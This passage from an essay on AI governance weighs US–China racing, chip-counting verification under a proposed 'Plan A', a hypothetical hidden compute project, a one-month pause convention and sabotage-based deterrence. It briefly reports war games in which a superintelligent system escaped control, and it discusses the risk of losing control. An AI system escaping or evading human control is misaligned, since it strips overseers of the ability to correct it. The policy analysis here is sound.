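China's own plans are better evidence. The AI+ Initiative, its most comprehensive national AI strategy, does not mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer. It aims to spread AI through industry, strengthen the economy and cope with demographic change. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 promises only to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". In the *People's Daily*, China's main economic planning body compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. The Chinese term for AGI can also mean "general-purpose AI", so an official who uses it may not mean a machine as capable as a skilled human. A serious state project to build AGI would need to centralise the country's computing power, and the government has made no concerted move to do so.

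China's 2017 national plan set the goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030, but wanting to lead is different from racing to superintelligence. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* separates military victory from economic victory, and compares the economic kind to securing oil rather than building nuclear weapons. A country that wants productive factories and foreign customers can be months behind and still do well, so it has much less reason to skip safety tests to finish first.

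Chinese companies are more ambitious. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, and in September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called superintelligence the ultimate goal. The state is also helping to pay for their computers. IFP's *Special Compute Zones* reports that the state-owned Bank of China has committed $140 billion to AI data centres for companies including DeepSeek and Alibaba.

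American companies are spending far more. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) puts the biggest US technology companies' 2026 spending on computing clusters at about $670 billion. The Bank of China's whole commitment is about a fifth of that one year's spending. But China's lower spending partly reflects a shortage of capital and advanced chips. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that betting everything on scale would not make sense for Chinese labs under these constraints. The labs might bet more on scale if the constraints eased.

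The public evidence therefore suggests that China's government is not yet racing to superintelligence, though some Chinese companies want to build it. This is only partly reassuring, because American companies began racing without a government plan and Chinese companies could do the same. A secret state project would also not appear in a Five-Year Plan, although a large one would be hard to hide.

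American policy may also change China's aims. The White House opened its 2025 action plan by declaring a race for "global dominance". At a conference in Shanghai that summer, a Chinese participant said this made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. But the US government has not always acted as if it were racing. Rendall and colleagues point out that it repeatedly loosened its export controls, for example by letting Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

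### How far behind Chinese models are

Chinese developers are only some months behind American ones, whatever their government intends. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led all open-weight models on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis on December 3. Alibaba claims its new Qwen4-Max rivals the models of Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (November 2026). Comparing public models may understate the American lead, because the leading US companies have stronger models they have not released.

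A country that is behind in AI can stay close to the leader without racing, because copying takes less effort than discovering. Daniel Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that many of the core ideas in Chinese AI come from American companies. Chinese developers can read about some of these ideas, train their models on American models' outputs, and perhaps benefit from espionage. He therefore thinks the most effective way to slow China would be to slow the United States.

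As a first step, he suggests requiring frontier companies to use 80 percent of their compute to serve customers and 20 percent for research and training, which may currently take up about half. He guesses this would slow progress by 25 to 50 percent, and thinks the government could enforce it easily because it would only have to check roughly what each data centre was doing. Kokotajlo now wishes Plan A had begun with domestic rules of this kind. The AI researcher Richard Ngo had objected that Plan A treats a deal with China as a precondition for regulation, when many Americans want regulation whatever China does.

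A follower that copies the leader slows down when the leader does, but it doesn't stop. In Gan's model, it still catches up after about a year. A longer slowdown would need China's agreement.

### Counting the chips

To verify a slowdown, each country must know that the other is using its declared chips only for permitted work and has no large stock of undeclared chips. Chips are worth counting because the most advanced AI needs so many of them. Kokotajlo's group estimates that about 99 percent of the computing power useful for AI progress is in large data centres. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the largest systems already contain more than 100,000 chips. If past trends continue, the leading system in 2030 will have two million chips and need 9 gigawatts of power.

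Governments could not rely on public information, however, because the systematic search behind that study found only an estimated 10 to 20 percent of AI supercomputers. Watching the best-known developers would not be enough either, because companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic had only a small fraction of the world's AI chips at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute*.

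Plan A would therefore track the chips themselves. Astral Codex Ten describes the procedure:

1. **Control new chips.** Only a few companies design advanced AI chips, and only a few factories make them. The United States and China would tell these firms to supply licensed customers only, and both would send inspectors to the factories.
2. **Find existing chips.** Most are in data centres so large that they are hard to hide. Investigators would trace the rest through the sales records of firms such as Nvidia and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. The plan's authors expect to find 98.5 percent.
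3. **Move them to licensed sites.** Each country would let the other's auditors inspect these data centres.
4. **Monitor the work.** Auditors would install equipment that reveals what the chips are doing and check that nobody has tampered with it. Engineers would need one or two years to get this technology ready.

The initial equipment would cost less than $10 billion, and monitoring would add perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data centre. On $670 billion of spending, that is roughly $0.7 billion to $6.7 billion a year. Companies would probably mind having to publish their research more than they would mind the cost, although their conversations with customers would stay private.

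Kokotajlo prefers continuous publication to monthly visits by government auditors. A company could break the rules for up to a month between visits. A small team of auditors might also mistake dangerous work for harmless alignment research, whereas rival companies reading the same records would have the skill and the motive to object.

### What a secret project could do

The plan also describes a scenario for how China might cheat. The government smuggles in chips and hides them beneath a hydroelectric dam, giving its secret project as much computing power as about 500,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At the start of 2029, the world has the equivalent of 200 million H100s, about half of them used for AI research, so the secret project has about one two-hundredth of the computing power of open research.

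That is still a huge project. Epoch AI estimates that chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s worldwide by the end of 2025, so the site would hold 2.5 percent of the total. If each chip needed 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of servers and cooling, the site would draw about 700 megawatts. Newer chips would need less, but the site would still need a large power supply, which the dam would provide.

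Some people fear that such a project could gain a decisive advantage in two years, rather than the decade or more that Kokotajlo's group expects. Kokotajlo replies that if so little compute were enough, the giant open data centres could reach superintelligence within months, and the world would be in even greater danger without a deal. He is right about that danger, but it doesn't make the deal any easier to enforce.

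Better algorithms are a more serious problem, because they let the same chips do more. Suppose the secret project never adds a chip but copies every new method that other researchers publish. The table shows how long the project would take to match what 100 million H100s could do at the start of 2029.

| Yearly improvement in algorithms | Time needed by the secret project |
|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 13 years |
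| 2 times | 7.6 years |
| 3 times | 4.8 years |

Plan A proposes slowing progress in algorithms and letting most improvement come from bigger training runs. It would also steer companies towards improvements that are hard to copy, such as huge libraries of training tasks. But governments cannot prevent every unexpected discovery, and under Plan A's publication rules a secret project would learn of such a discovery immediately.

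Tom Davidson, who co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, suggests the opposite approach of letting algorithms improve while limiting chips. If the agreement collapsed, neither country would then have a large stock of new chips to race with. Kokotajlo calls this "a very reasonable alternative". Its drawback, as the table shows, is that faster progress in algorithms makes a hidden cluster more dangerous while the agreement lasts. Rendall and colleagues expect that in the long run, better algorithms will let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. Counting chips can therefore support a slowdown for some years, but probably not forever.

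Chip smuggling could prevent an agreement even if nobody meant to cheat. Chinese officials may not know where all the smuggled chips in their country are, and American officials might not believe them if they said they didn't know. Kokotajlo thinks export controls have probably made cooperation less likely, and he would either enforce them properly or repeal them. Enforcement would suit Dario Amodei, who wants the controls to preserve democracies' lead.

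Even with perfect monitoring, people would need to interpret the results. If 10,000 chips were missing, officials would have to decide whether someone had made a clerical error or started a secret project. Kokotajlo worries most that regulators will approve a dangerous project that they can see in full.

### Whether both governments would want a deal

Even if an agreement can be verified, governments may have no reason to sign it. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that Plan A attracts China by giving it access to American algorithms and time to catch up, which are the concessions Washington is most likely to reject. But if a deal preserved a decisive American advantage, China would see it as containment.

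Kokotajlo partly agrees. He thinks China's leaders probably don't take loss of control very seriously and believe that time is on their side, which would give them little reason to sign. They might change their minds after more incidents like the attack on Hugging Face, or if they concluded that a chip shortage would stop them from catching up. He suspects the United States would be more reluctant than China, because the leading country is more likely to think everything is fine.

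Fear can change what governments are willing to do. In about 100 war games run by Kokotajlo's group, players often had the United States and China agree to shut down AI together, but usually too late, after a superintelligent system had escaped control. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) quote Kokotajlo comparing Plan A to the Second World War, when American and Soviet officials coordinated constantly while the Soviet Union spied on the Manhattan Project. The comparison shows that rivals can cooperate without trust, but the United States and the Soviet Union were fighting a common enemy that had already attacked one of them.

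### MacAskill's one-month convention

The philosopher William MacAskill asks much less of governments at the start. In *A global convention to govern the intelligence explosion*, published by the research organisation Forethought in January 2026, he proposes that governments agree in advance on what marks the beginning of an intelligence explosion. A panel of experts would decide when AI had crossed that threshold, guided by test results, AI investment and economic data.

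The United States would commit in advance to pause frontier development for one month at that point and hold a convention. Any country that verifiably paused too, and did not steal models, could send delegates. They would draft treaties on further AI development and on other problems an intelligence explosion might bring, such as who owns resources in space and how to protect democracy once machines can replace soldiers. The delegates could also extend the pause.

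MacAskill thinks a one-month pause is short enough to be politically possible. If the United States led by five months, it would give up at most a fifth of its lead, and less if its rivals paused too. Pausing would also give rivals less reason to attack or steal its models. Governments would negotiate when the danger was clear and AI could help them think, but before one country had become far more powerful than the rest.

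He concedes that the plan might fail if the leader was only a few months ahead or if the intelligence explosion was very fast. The leader might also ignore the treaties once it had superintelligence, although the delegates could try to prevent this by agreeing to develop AI jointly from then on. If experts declared that the threshold had been crossed too early and nothing happened, governments might be unwilling to pause again. A month is also too short to design and install monitoring equipment, so countries that wanted a longer pause would need to have it ready beforehand.

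### Threatening to sabotage a rival

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe a way to restrain a race without a treaty. A state that saw a rival close to dominance through AI would sabotage the rival's project. It could begin with spying and covert cyberattacks that spoil training runs, then openly attack power supplies, and finally bomb the data centres. If every state expected this, none would try to gain dominance. The three call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

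Schmidt and Wang had warned loudly about China, but the paper they wrote with Hendrycks also recognises the danger of a race. The three fear that officials desperate not to fall behind would accept "a double-digit risk of losing control". Sabotage by rivals would make racing less attractive because the leader could not expect to keep its advantage.

Nuclear deterrence threatens punishment after an attack that everyone can see, whereas this scheme requires a state to act on uncertain evidence before its rival succeeds. Suppose a state would lose 100 if its rival succeeded, and 30 from retaliation and the risk of war if it attempted sabotage. If sabotage was sure to work, the state should attack once it thought the rival had more than a 30 percent chance of success. If sabotage worked only half the time, that threshold would rise to 60 percent. A rival that could protect or hide its data centres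 would therefore have less to fear, and the two sides might disagree about how close the project was to success.

Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt the scheme for reasons like these in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (2025). In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of MIRI examines how the scheme would have to change to deter anyone.

Plan A would make such threats less dangerous by putting them inside an agreement. Each country could see the other's research, and its new chips would stop working unless they kept receiving a code from the rival, so neither country would need missiles to enforce the deal. But Davidson points out that a country that switched off its rival's chips would expect to lose its own, and with them much of its economy. It might tolerate the cheating instead.

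Kokotajlo replies that carrying out the threat should be harmful, so that governments do it only to prevent something worse. He admits that the threat could fail in an ambiguous case, such as if an American company said it had found a safe path to superintelligence and other countries thought it was probably right. Those countries might not dare to destroy the data centres, and everyone would then depend on the company's safety case being correct.

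### What governments have agreed

By December 2026, no international agreement limited how fast anyone could develop AI. China and the United States had both signed the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, which recognised that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Neither commitment came with inspections. In the spring of 2026, the two governments were considering official talks about AI, with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leading the American side, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that Transformer cites.

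On November 9, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026) reports that the companies promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Google and Meta did sign the White House accord, but it doesn't limit the speed of AI development either. Shared alerts might still lead governments to take the danger more seriously, because they would hear about incidents sooner.

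Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, November 2026). If governments met his deadline but only then began to develop the monitoring technology that Plan A needs, the technology would be ready between late 2028 and late 2029. That would be somewhere between about the time Kokotajlo expects AI research to be fully automated and a year after it.
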